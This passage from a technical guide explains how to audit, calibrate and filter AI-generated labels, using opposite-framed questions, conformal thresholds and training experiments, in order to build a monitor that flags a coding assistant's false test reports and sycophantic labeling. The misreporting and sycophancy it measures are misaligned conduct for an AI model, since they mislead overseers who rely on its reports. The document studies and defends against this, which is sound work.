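An audit can find no errors even when some labels are wrong. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A clean audit of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1 percent, or 1,000 wrong labels in 100,000.

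The overall rate can hide a serious problem in one class. The 12 errors might be distributed like this:

| Group of kept labels | Audited | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "accurate" | 180 | 5 | 2.8% | 1.2–6.3% |
| Labeled "misreported" | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
| Also passes the "I think" pair | 150 | 3 | 2% | 0.7–5.7% |
| Fails the "I think" pair | 50 | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |

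The first two rows divide the 200 labels by class. About a third of the "misreported" labels are wrong, which matters a great deal if the dataset will be used to train a monitor to flag misreports. But the sample has only 20 of these labels, too few for a precise estimate, so it's better to audit 100 from each class and weight each error rate by that class's share of the kept labels. If "misreported" labels make up 10 percent of those kept, and the audits find 35 errors among them and 3 in the other class, the estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 35 = 6.2 percent.

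All 200 labels passed a pair of questions ending in "right?". The engineer then asked about each one again with the more strongly leading "I think" pair, and the last two rows split the labels by whether they passed it. In this invented audit, labels that failed the stronger pair are nine times as likely to be wrong as those that passed. If real data showed the same pattern, the engineer could use the stronger pair on the whole dataset, or keep both groups and place less trust in the labels that failed.

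Auditors make mistakes too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with different people seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5 percent of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality, and on 33.2 percent when one model had written all the answers. With that much disagreement, many of the labels an audit marks as wrong could be correct.

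### From a pass to a confidence

The audit also lets the engineer assign a confidence to each label. In the example, labels that pass both pairs get 98 percent, and those that pass only the weaker pair get 82 percent. These two points form a crude calibration curve, which relates a score to the share of labels that are correct. With a finer score and a larger audit, the engineer can fit a smooth curve, for instance with logistic regression.

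Two common measures describe how good such confidences are, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across groups of labels with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

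Suppose the labeler itself had reported 99 percent confidence for the 150 labels that pass both pairs and 95 percent for the other 50. The gaps are 1 and 13 points, so

ECE = 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.04

Brier = [147 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.99² + 41 × 0.05² + 9 × 0.95²] / 200 = 0.056

| Confidence attached to the 200 labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for every label | 0.060 | 0.060 |
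| 99% or 95%, as reported by the labeler | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 94% for every label | 0 | 0.056 |
| 98% or 82%, from the audit | 0 | 0.052 |

Assigning every label a confidence of 94 percent gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone find the errors. The last row has a lower Brier score because its confidences also separate better labels from worse ones. The two ECEs of zero are slightly optimistic because the confidences were tested on the same 200 labels used to set them, so a fair test needs a second audit.

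### When the estimate expires

An audit's results apply only to the labeler, prompt and mix of items it tested. If the share of labels that fail the stronger pair rises from 25 to 50 percent, the overall error rate rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though the labels that pass and the labels that fail are each as accurate as before.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how much the labeling model and the prompt can matter. In a graduate course, 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using difficult science and math questions. On science questions where at least 80 percent of a model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36 percent of the time for GPT-4.1 mini and 48 percent for the larger GPT-4.1. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered this error rate from 39 to 28 percent. An engineer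 who switched from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 and kept the old estimate would have underestimated the error rate by 12 percentage points.

The accuracy of consistent labels also depends on the subject. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B rated each response three times and gave the same rating 97.3 percent of the time. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same rating less often, 92.3 percent of the time, but its ratings agreed better with human ratings overall.

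### Consistency and accuracy across models

Models that contradict themselves less often tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges by showing them pairs of answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict failed to reverse. They compared the judges' inconsistency with their error rates on two benchmarks with known answers. The rank correlations were 0.80 and 0.89, where 1 means that inconsistency and error rate put the judges in the same order. A second measure of inconsistency, the number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a coherent ranking, gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.88.

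The relationship was much weaker in an experiment by Oesterheld, which a colleague reposted on the forum LessWrong. Models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, along with 398 slightly reworded versions. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.38, excluding one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is not statistically significant. The rank correlation was 0.36 without that model and 0.35 with it. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models despite its small size.

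In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a check that closely resembles an opposite-framed pair. They asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not, and checked whether the two added up to one. Once the outcomes were known, they compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation was 0.60 or 0.67, depending on how they measured violations. On questions generated from news articles, it was −0.36 or −0.13, so the forecasters that violated the check more were, if anything, slightly better.

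Checks on conditional probabilities did better, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92 across both sets of questions. These checks test whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both A and B. A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50 percent to every question, but passing many different checks is harder without a coherent view of the world.

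Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by adjusting them to be more consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate. An engineer who keeps rewriting a prompt to raise the pass rate could likewise improve consistency without improving accuracy. Oesterheld tested something similar by running the same model with many random combinations of prompt and temperature. For GPT-5 Nano, the combinations that made it more consistent also tended to make it more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.24 over 116 combinations. For Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03 over 105 combinations.

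### Consistency and accuracy within one model

Correlations between consistency and accuracy across models can help an engineer choose a labeler, but filtering helps only if a single labeler's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. The invented models below show that a correlation across models doesn't guarantee much of a difference within one model. For simplicity, none of them passes the consistency check by luck, and each is right half the time on the items where it contradicts itself.

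| Model | Contradicts itself | Firm errors | Error with one framing | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 10% | 8.3% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 25% | 22.2% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Inconsistency predicts error perfectly across the three models, but the filter removes only a fifth of each model's errors. For model C, it discards as many correct labels as incorrect ones. The high correlations that Feng and colleagues report could therefore occur whether the filter is useful or nearly useless.

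Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) provide the most useful item-level evidence in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four finance datasets, mostly professional exams, and made three variants of each question for each of up to ten kinds of change. The changes included paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text and reversing the question with a negation. They scored agreement among the answers to the original question and the three variants from 0 to 1, and kept items that scored at least 0.8.

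The filter kept 89.7 percent of the 23,170 results. Calculated from the reported counts, the error rate was 8.7 percent before filtering, 5.8 percent among the results kept and 33.7 percent among those removed. The odds of an error were 8.2 times as high among the removed results, which had low consistency, so consistency clearly helps predict whether an individual result is wrong. But 60 percent of all the errors passed the filter, and it removed about two right answers for each wrong one (1,577 right and 801 wrong).

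Zhang and colleagues add that a stricter threshold hardly helps, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduces the share of results that are both consistent and wrong from 7.2 to 5.05 percent. This comparison is limited, because one dissenting answer out of four on a multiple-choice question lowers the consistency score to 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires unanimity. A finer score based on more answers might have separated the errors better, but no threshold could remove the 78 percent of consistent errors in which the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

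The negated questions come closest to opposite framing. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistently wrong on 0.24 percent of them and GPT-5.5 on 6.26 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of these errors occurred because the models missed the negation. None of the variants used a leading premise, so the error rates for opposite-framed pairs could be higher or lower. Before relying on a consistency filter in a new field, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the remaining error on a small labeled sample and publishing that error alongside the consistency score.

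### Other signs of confidence

An engineer can also ask the labeler for a confidence score or, with access to token probabilities, see how strongly it favored its answer. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compared several such signals for judges choosing the better of two responses. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

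| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Whether the verdicts in both orders agree | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Token probabilities averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |
| Agreement among five simulated annotators | 0.182 | 0.600 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst AUROC. It was roughly right on average but did little to show which verdicts to trust, and its AUROC was also close to 0.5 for the other three judges. The comparison between the third and fourth rows matters most for the opposite-framing check. Both use the same two calls, but averaging the probabilities beat checking whether the two verdicts agree on both ECE and AUROC, for every judge and dataset in the main tests.

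The last row is a method from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). It shows the judge example verdicts from several people, one person at a time, and measures confidence as the average probability the judge gives to the winning verdict. This was clearly the best signal in the paper's own tests. With GPT-4 Turbo judging chat responses, it had an ECE of 0.095 and an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.217 and 0.642 for token probabilities. Each method did best in the paper that proposed it, on different models and data, so an engineer should compare the candidates on the gold audit instead of choosing one from the literature.

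Stated confidence becomes more useful if the labeler also rates the opposite claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan and assigns 60 percent to his being born in 1980 and also to his being born in 1990. They found that a model's total confidence in rival claims tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly. When the total confidence in a claim and its rivals exceeds 100 percent, they divide the claim's confidence by that total. If a labeler gives 90 percent to "accurate" and 60 percent to "inaccurate", its corrected confidence in "accurate" is 0.9/1.5, or 60 percent.

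On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answers had an ECE of 0.547, and the correction lowered it to 0.164. Repeated sampling alone lowered it to 0.220, and combining repeated sampling with the correction lowered it to 0.089. These results rely on token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the text the model wrote, the combination still had a lower ECE than repeated sampling, but it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.750 for repeated sampling.

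Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, but a consistent bias also produces agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B's individual verdicts on one benchmark matched its majority verdict 98.7 percent of the time, yet 36.7 percent of its verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places. Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer to a science question kept the same content under two random reorderings of the options in only 35 percent of cases. Agreement among samples still predicted correctness in all of Ding's comparisons, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. In a test with 50 science questions, agreement ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence or token probability, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

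Agreement between two models is better evidence if their mistakes are independent, but models' mistakes mostly aren't. Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both consistently got wrong, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. In Ding's exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys.

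### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An engineer who has a confidence score still has to decide how high it must be. Jung and colleagues describe a way to choose the threshold so that the labels above it agree with people at a guaranteed rate:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. Both might be 10 percent.
2. Collect human labels for a random sample of items, called the calibration set. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. Have the judge label the same items and record its confidence.
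3. Start with a high threshold. Count the disagreements among the items that reach it, and use the binomial distribution to find the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible at confidence 1 − δ.
4. If this upper bound is no more than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that succeeded.
5. From then on, keep a label only if its confidence reaches that threshold.

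With α and δ both at 10 percent, the calculation might go like this:

| Threshold | Items that reach it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The procedure selects a threshold of 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is still below 10 percent, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be 10.4 percent. The first threshold must also admit at least 22 items, because with fewer, the upper bound on the error rate would exceed 10 percent even if there were no errors.

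Testing many thresholds would normally increase the risk that a bad one passes by luck. This procedure avoids that increase by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from highest to lowest, and stopping at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the upper bound keeps the chance of that at or below δ.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on comparisons of summaries, aiming for 90 percent agreement with people. They used three judges in sequence, starting with the cheapest and passing uncertain items to a stronger one, and divided δ equally among them. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8 percent of the time and labeled 55.7 percent of the items. When they instead gave GPT-4 Turbo the lowest threshold that kept observed disagreement on the audit within the limit, it met the target only 47.5 percent of the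 time.

The guarantee requires the calibration items to come from the same source as the items to be labeled, and it assumes that disagreement becomes more common as the threshold falls. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate violation of the first condition by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and testing on responses from another. The method still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time, but the users' questions were of the same kind in both groups. The guarantee also concerns agreement with the majority of human annotators, who may be wrong, and it covers the kept labels as a whole, so one language or topic could have a much higher error rate. People also agreed with each other less on the items the judges declined, so the surviving labels are for easier items, as with any filter of this kind.

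### Using pair consistency as the score

A pass-or-fail score works poorly for this procedure because it has only two levels. If the upper bound on the error rate of the passing labels is 11 percent and that is too high, the engineer can't tighten the threshold slightly and has to reject them all.

The stance from the section on scoring gives a finer score. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the verdict "accurate" under the two framings, and p̄ is their average, the confidence in the favored verdict is the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄. A labeler that gives "accurate" a probability of 0.95 under both framings scores 0.95. One that leans toward "accurate" but also tends to say yes, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, scores 0.60. One that always says yes scores 0.50, the lowest possible value. Without access to token probabilities, the engineer can ask each question five times and use the share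 of the ten verdicts that match the majority.

Badshah and colleagues use the same average, but with swapped responses instead of opposite premises. Their rule for setting the threshold is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 10 percent, each correct label above the threshold in the calibration set adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The engineer takes the lowest confidence threshold that leaves a total of at least one point. The 300 items in the last row of the table above add 27.6 points and subtract 21.6, leaving 6, so the rule allows a threshold of 0.80. The guarantee limits the error rate on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds for at least 90 percent of those sets individually.

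In 1,000 random splits, the average error rate among the kept verdicts was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. On MT-Bench, the method kept 25 percent of the weakest judge's verdicts and 54 percent of the strongest judge's. The method assumes that calibration items and new items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the prompts or the mix of items can break that assumption. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) makes the same assumption and also requires the loss to only rise or only fall as the threshold increases.

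Nobody seems to have tested either procedure with leading premises. The guarantee would still hold, because the mathematics doesn't depend on where the score comes from, but the number of surviving labels might differ. Firm errors score as high as firm correct answers, and they make up 14.3 percent of the firm answers in the example with 1,000 coding replies. If the engineer sets a limit of 10 percent, Jung and colleagues' procedure will usually find no acceptable threshold and keep nothing. The engineer then knows that the labeler isn't good enough for the task, which a high pass rate would have hidden.

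## Testing whether filtered labels train a better model

A filter can make labels more accurate without improving the model trained on them. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) reported an early example in *TrueTeacher*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter student model to classify whether an article supports everything in its summary. The training labels came from FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, which marked about 1.4 million machine-written summaries as supported or unsupported.

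Experts checked 50 "supported" labels and 50 "unsupported" ones. Ten of the "supported" labels were wrong but only one of the "unsupported" labels was, so FLAN-PaLM was biased toward answering yes. The researchers therefore asked it again about each summary it had labeled supported ("Are you sure that the summary can be inferred from the document?") and removed the summary if it answered no. This self-verification removed 15 percent of the dataset and raised label accuracy by about 5 percent. But the student did no better with the filtered labels. In tests with 100,000 examples, its AUROC (the ranking measure from the previous section) was 86.4 percent with unfiltered labels and 86 percent with filtered ones.

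Self-verification only pushes the labeler to doubt a yes, while an opposite-framed pair of questions pushes it once toward yes and once toward no, which tests both kinds of label. But anyone who measures only label accuracy could make the same mistake with opposite framing.

### Why the student did not improve

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the labels, at 89 percent accuracy, were already good enough and that the student could tolerate some noise. A student trained only on 100,000 of the unfiltered labels scored 85.2, slightly above FLAN-PaLM's 84.9, so it evidently did not copy all of its teacher's errors.

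Another of their experiments suggests that noise did matter. When they reversed labels at random to raise the error rate by 5.5 percentage points, the large student's score fell from 86.4 to 85.5. A much smaller student's score fell further, from 81.9 to 79.1. If removing errors helps about as much as adding them hurts, the filter should have raised the large student's score by nearly a point. The small student might have gained more, but the paper reports the filter's effect only for the large one.

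Losing hard examples may have canceled the gain from cleaner labels. The summaries that FLAN-PaLM was uncertain about were probably close to the border between supported and unsupported, and filtering left fewer of them in the student's training data. The 0.4 drop could also be due to chance.

AUROC can also miss an improvement, because it measures only how well the student ranks the summaries. Suppose the labeler marks a fraction r of the unsupported summaries as supported, regardless of their content. If the true probability that a summary is supported is p, the student learns p + r(1 − p) instead. With r = 0.2, a true probability of 0.4 becomes 0.52, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would accept a summary that it should flag. The AUROC doesn't change, because the summaries stay in the same order. A sycophantic labeler errs mostly in one direction, so a test of the opposite-framing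 check also has to count the unsupported summaries accepted and the supported ones flagged at the threshold the monitor will use.

### Filtering with other judges

Later experiments show that cleaning can help the trained model but often harms it. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored each trained model's responses. The table shows the average scores for four of the methods; higher is better.

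| Treatment of suspect comparisons | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most of the six disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

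Removal by majority vote was the only method that beat no cleaning on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases. With four other base models, removal by majority vote raised the score in 11 of 16 cases.

Removing suspect comparisons usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 comparisons that the majority vote had rejected in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, so neither label would have been useful. An opposite-framing filter could likewise improve a model by removing bad questions, even if it did little about sycophancy.

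The PKU-SafeRLHF results may partly reflect chance. The unanimous rule removes only the comparisons that all six reward models reject, while the majority rule also removes those that most of them reject. Yet the score fell to 3.27 with the unanimous rule and rose to 8.48 with the majority rule. Label quality alone can hardly explain this, and scores may vary a lot between training runs. The main comparison also has no random subset of equal size, so it is unclear how much of each change came from having less data.

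Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with 40 million preference pairs. In a small test of one round of their procedure, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's benchmark average by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Over eight rounds, the AI-only filter reached an average of 74.2, compared with 72.2 for unfiltered data and 79.0 for a filter that also used human-verified examples.

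Liu and colleagues used two reward models to filter millions more pairs. They trained the first, the gold model, only on human-verified labels. The second was the best model from the earlier rounds, which had learned from AI labels guided by human-verified examples. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the gold model and with either the second reward model or a group of language models. They also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs. To test the two-model filter, they asked people to judge random samples of kept and reversed pairs.

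| Reward models used | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama model | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from earlier rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the Gemma model alone. The big improvement came from the gold model, which had information from people. An opposite-framed pair adds no outside information, so it can't justify reversing a label.

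The curated data produced better reward models. In an early version of the dataset, curated pairs steadily improved the starting model, while 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not. This is good evidence that label quality can matter in training, but most of the improvement depended on human guidance, which the opposite-framing check does not include.

### Removing contradictory judgments

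Some filters are closer to opposite framing because they rely on contradictions within one judge's answers. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had a model predict which of two programs people would prefer. The judge compared the programs on a list of criteria, then repeated the comparison with the programs in the opposite order. The researchers discarded any verdict that changed, and a final judge decided based on the rest.

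This step raised the accuracy of the final decisions from 63.6 to 64.6 percent, or about 38 more correct decisions across the 3,785 test cases. It also corrected a strong preference for the program shown first. Before filtering, 44.4 percent of the verdicts favored the first program and 31.5 percent favored the second. After filtering, the shares were 40.3 and 42.0 percent.

The reported counts are inconsistent, however. Li and colleagues write that the filter removed 25,464 verdicts, about 34 percent of the total, but also that the total fell from 75,177 to 55,511. That is a fall of 19,666, or 26 percent. The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on which count is right, but anyone using these figures to estimate how many labels they will lose should allow for either rate.

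If the totals and percentages are right, the filter removed verdicts very unevenly. It removed about 11,000 verdicts for the program shown first and about 8,300 ties, but only about 400 verdicts for the program shown second. This makes sense for a judge that favors whichever program comes first. When it chose the second program, it did so despite that bias, so it usually chose the same program again after the swap.

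*CriterAlign* differs from the opposite-framing check in two ways. Swapping the programs tests whether the judge prefers one position, so a judge that agrees with whatever the asker suggests could still pass. The method also discards individual pieces of evidence rather than whole cases, so every case still gets a final decision. The researchers did not train a model on the results.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did train models, using a method that removes a different kind of contradiction. When a judge compares several responses in pairs, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With four responses per question, such cycles appeared in 5 to 9 percent of cases, even with strong judges. The method, Topological Consensus Rewards, looks for the ranking that fits most of the comparisons and removes the comparisons that contradict it. Each response's reward is its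 wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons.

The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on 1,000 user queries with these rewards, running each method five times. The model averaged 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It averaged 51.6 both with all the comparisons and when the researchers resolved the cycles by removing comparisons at random. The gain of 1.3 points is about two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But in a further test, the method beat unfiltered comparisons with each of four different judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

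This is the most informative of these training experiments for the opposite-framing check because it includes a control that removes comparisons at random. Random removal did not help, which suggests that the benefit came from which comparisons the method removed. But Liu and colleagues designed the method for random errors. A judge that always prefers longer answers produces no cycles, and one that consistently follows a leading template might not either. Opposite framing is meant to catch errors caused by leading templates. The cycle method keeps every response in training, so it avoids the selection bias that comes from discarding whole items.

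The judge-prompt experiment gives another reason not to choose a prompt for its consistency alone. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3 percent) had the lowest accuracy, at 76.8 percent, while the one with the most cycles (6.7 percent) had the highest, at 85.7 percent. The cautious prompts produced more ties, which left fewer comparisons that could form a cycle. A labeler that often answers "can't tell" could look consistent for the same reason.

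### Are easy or hard examples better for training?

An opposite-framing filter tends to keep items that are easy for the labeler. This may help or harm the trained model, depending partly on a question researchers still dispute.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues found in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026) that models perform better when trained on easy pairs of responses, in which one response is much better than the other. To separate difficulty from labeling errors, they treated a reward model's scores as the truth. The result held for reward models, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest for small models and persisted when the scores were noisy. Training on the easiest 20 percent of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Lin, Lu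 and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis and experiments with three open models.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty differently in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half of a dataset, used them to predict the preferences in the other half, and counted the pairs predicted worst as hard. Four models performed better when trained with DPO on the easiest 50 or 60 percent of the pairs than on all of them. When the hard pairs were saved for last, as *Curriculum-RLAIF* recommends, performance still fell once training reached them.

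Hard pairs may lower performance because more of their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent, but performance still fell. They conclude that labeling errors were not the main cause. However, reversing every label in a group fixes more labels than it breaks only if more than half were wrong. If a third were wrong, the errors could have done damage that this test would not have revealed.

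Their other explanation is that the hard pairs were beyond what the models could learn. In a test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. A filter could therefore help a small monitor but limit a larger one trained on the same labels.

Other studies favor hard examples. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs whose two responses get similar scores. Training on the selected 10 percent of the data beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 percent of cases. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that in GRPO training on math problems, the hardest examples improved performance by more than 30 percentage points over easy ones in some configurations. Only the hardest examples brought meaningful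 gains on a much harder test.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". In the math study, hard problems are ones that the model being trained rarely solves, and each has a correct answer that a program can check. The model can learn from both its failures and its occasional successes on these problems. It may learn little from a pair of almost equally good responses, even if the pair is labeled correctly. The opposite-framing check rejects items that are hard in a third sense, because the labeler contradicts itself on them. These items may be easy for the model being trained, for example if an ambiguous word confused the labeler.

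The results for easy examples suggest that filtering could help, but they also make any improvement harder to interpret. A model trained on filtered labels might improve because its examples were easier, even if the leading premises exposed no sycophancy. In that case, selecting items by the labeler's confidence on a neutral question could work as well and cost less. The studies of easy examples also mostly measure average performance, while a monitor may need to handle a few difficult cases well.

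The math results suggest that correctly labeled hard examples can be valuable, but they don't justify training on the labeler's guesses about those examples.

### The missing experiment

The closest published proposal for filtering by framing is in an appendix by Ghafouri and colleagues. They suggest that, before training a reward model, developers exclude human ratings on items where the framing strongly affects the answer. They warn that this could discard valid ratings along with noise, and suggest giving doubtful ratings less weight as a gentler option. They do not report testing either method.

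Suppose an engineer wants to run the missing experiment by training a monitor to detect inaccurate test reports. The engineer has 20,000 of the coding assistant's replies with their logs and can get the true labels by rerunning the tests. The next table assumes the pass rates from the earlier example with 1,000 replies, which were 79 percent for opposite framing and 85 percent for two neutral wordings.

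| Training set | How the labels are made | Calls per reply | Replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | One neutral question | 1 | 20,000 |
| Random subset | The same labels, chosen at random | 1 | 15,800 |
| Filtered | Opposite-framed pairs, consistent ones only | 2 | 15,800 |
| Averaged | Both leading framings, averaged into a soft label | 2 | 20,000 |
| Neutral check | Two neutral wordings, matching answers only | 2 | 17,000 |

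The random subset shows how much training on fewer examples hurts the monitor. The averaged set tests whether it is better to keep every reply and record the labeler's uncertainty. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) handles position bias in a similar way. A judge scores each pair of responses in both orders, and the average becomes part of the reward. The neutral check takes as much compute as the filter, so it shows whether the leading premises add anything beyond asking twice.

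If unlabeled replies are plentiful, the engineer should add an unfiltered set of 40,000 replies, which takes the same 40,000 calls as the filter. The neutral check also needs a version randomly cut to 15,800 replies, so that a difference in size can't explain the result. Filtering changes the share of each class, so the engineer should weight every set to restore the original shares.

Each monitor should start from the same model and train for the same number of steps. The labeler must also stay the same throughout. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes training a judge with a reward based partly on agreement among its own answers. A labeler trained this way might pass more opposite-framed pairs without making fewer firm errors.

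The engineer would need to train on each set several times, because scores vary between runs. In the experiments on preference cycles, Arena-Hard scores typically had a standard deviation of about one point across runs. With that much variation, the engineer would need about 16 runs per set for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Training a small monitor takes little compute, but the engineer should also try a larger one, because the best amount of hard data may depend on the monitor's size.

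With true labels, the engineer can make a further comparison by training monitors again on the random subset and the filtered set, using the true labels instead of the AI labels. The table gives invented accuracies.

| Replies | AI labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 80% | 88% |
| Filtered | 82% | 85% |

With AI labels, the model trained on the filtered set scores two points higher than the one trained on the random subset. With true labels, it scores three points lower, because the filtered set lacks the items that failed. Wrong labels lower the score by eight points for the random subset but only three for the filtered set, so cleaner labels add five points. The filter works in this case, but the engineer could gain more by having a program or a person label the items that failed.

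### Measuring the trained monitors

The test set should be a random sample of replies that the engineer never used for training or filtered by consistency. Removing inconsistent items from the test set would leave mostly easy cases and hide the filter's main drawback. Besides AUROC, the results should include the share of inaccurate reports that each monitor misses and the share of accurate ones that it wrongly flags, with audit intervals wherever people supplied the labels.

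The evaluation needs to report results separately for hard cases, defined in advance by features such as a long log or a misleading summary line. Reporting accuracy on the test replies that the labeler would have failed is also useful, because the filtered monitor was not trained on any examples of that kind.

Sycophancy toward the asker and sycophancy toward the reply need separate measures, because the filter might reduce only the first. To measure the first, the engineer asks the trained monitor both leading questions and counts how often it agrees with both. To measure the second, the engineer writes a plain and a very confident version of each false report and checks whether the monitor accepts the confident version more often.

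If the monitor will provide rewards for a coding assistant, the experiment has to include training the assistant. In developing the Skywork models, Liu and colleagues found that reward models whose scores on a popular benchmark rose from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve on other benchmarks. A monitor that scores better might therefore not produce a more honest assistant. The final measure would be the share of the assistant's reports that make false claims about tests.

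### Results that would favor or sink the filter

Before the experiment, the engineer should decide how large a gain in accuracy would justify the second call, perhaps one percentage point. The filter succeeds if the monitor trained on its labels beats the monitors from the random subset and the neutral check by at least that much, does no worse on hard cases, and is less sycophantic toward the asker. If more replies are easy to get, that monitor should also beat the one trained on the unfiltered set of 40,000 replies.

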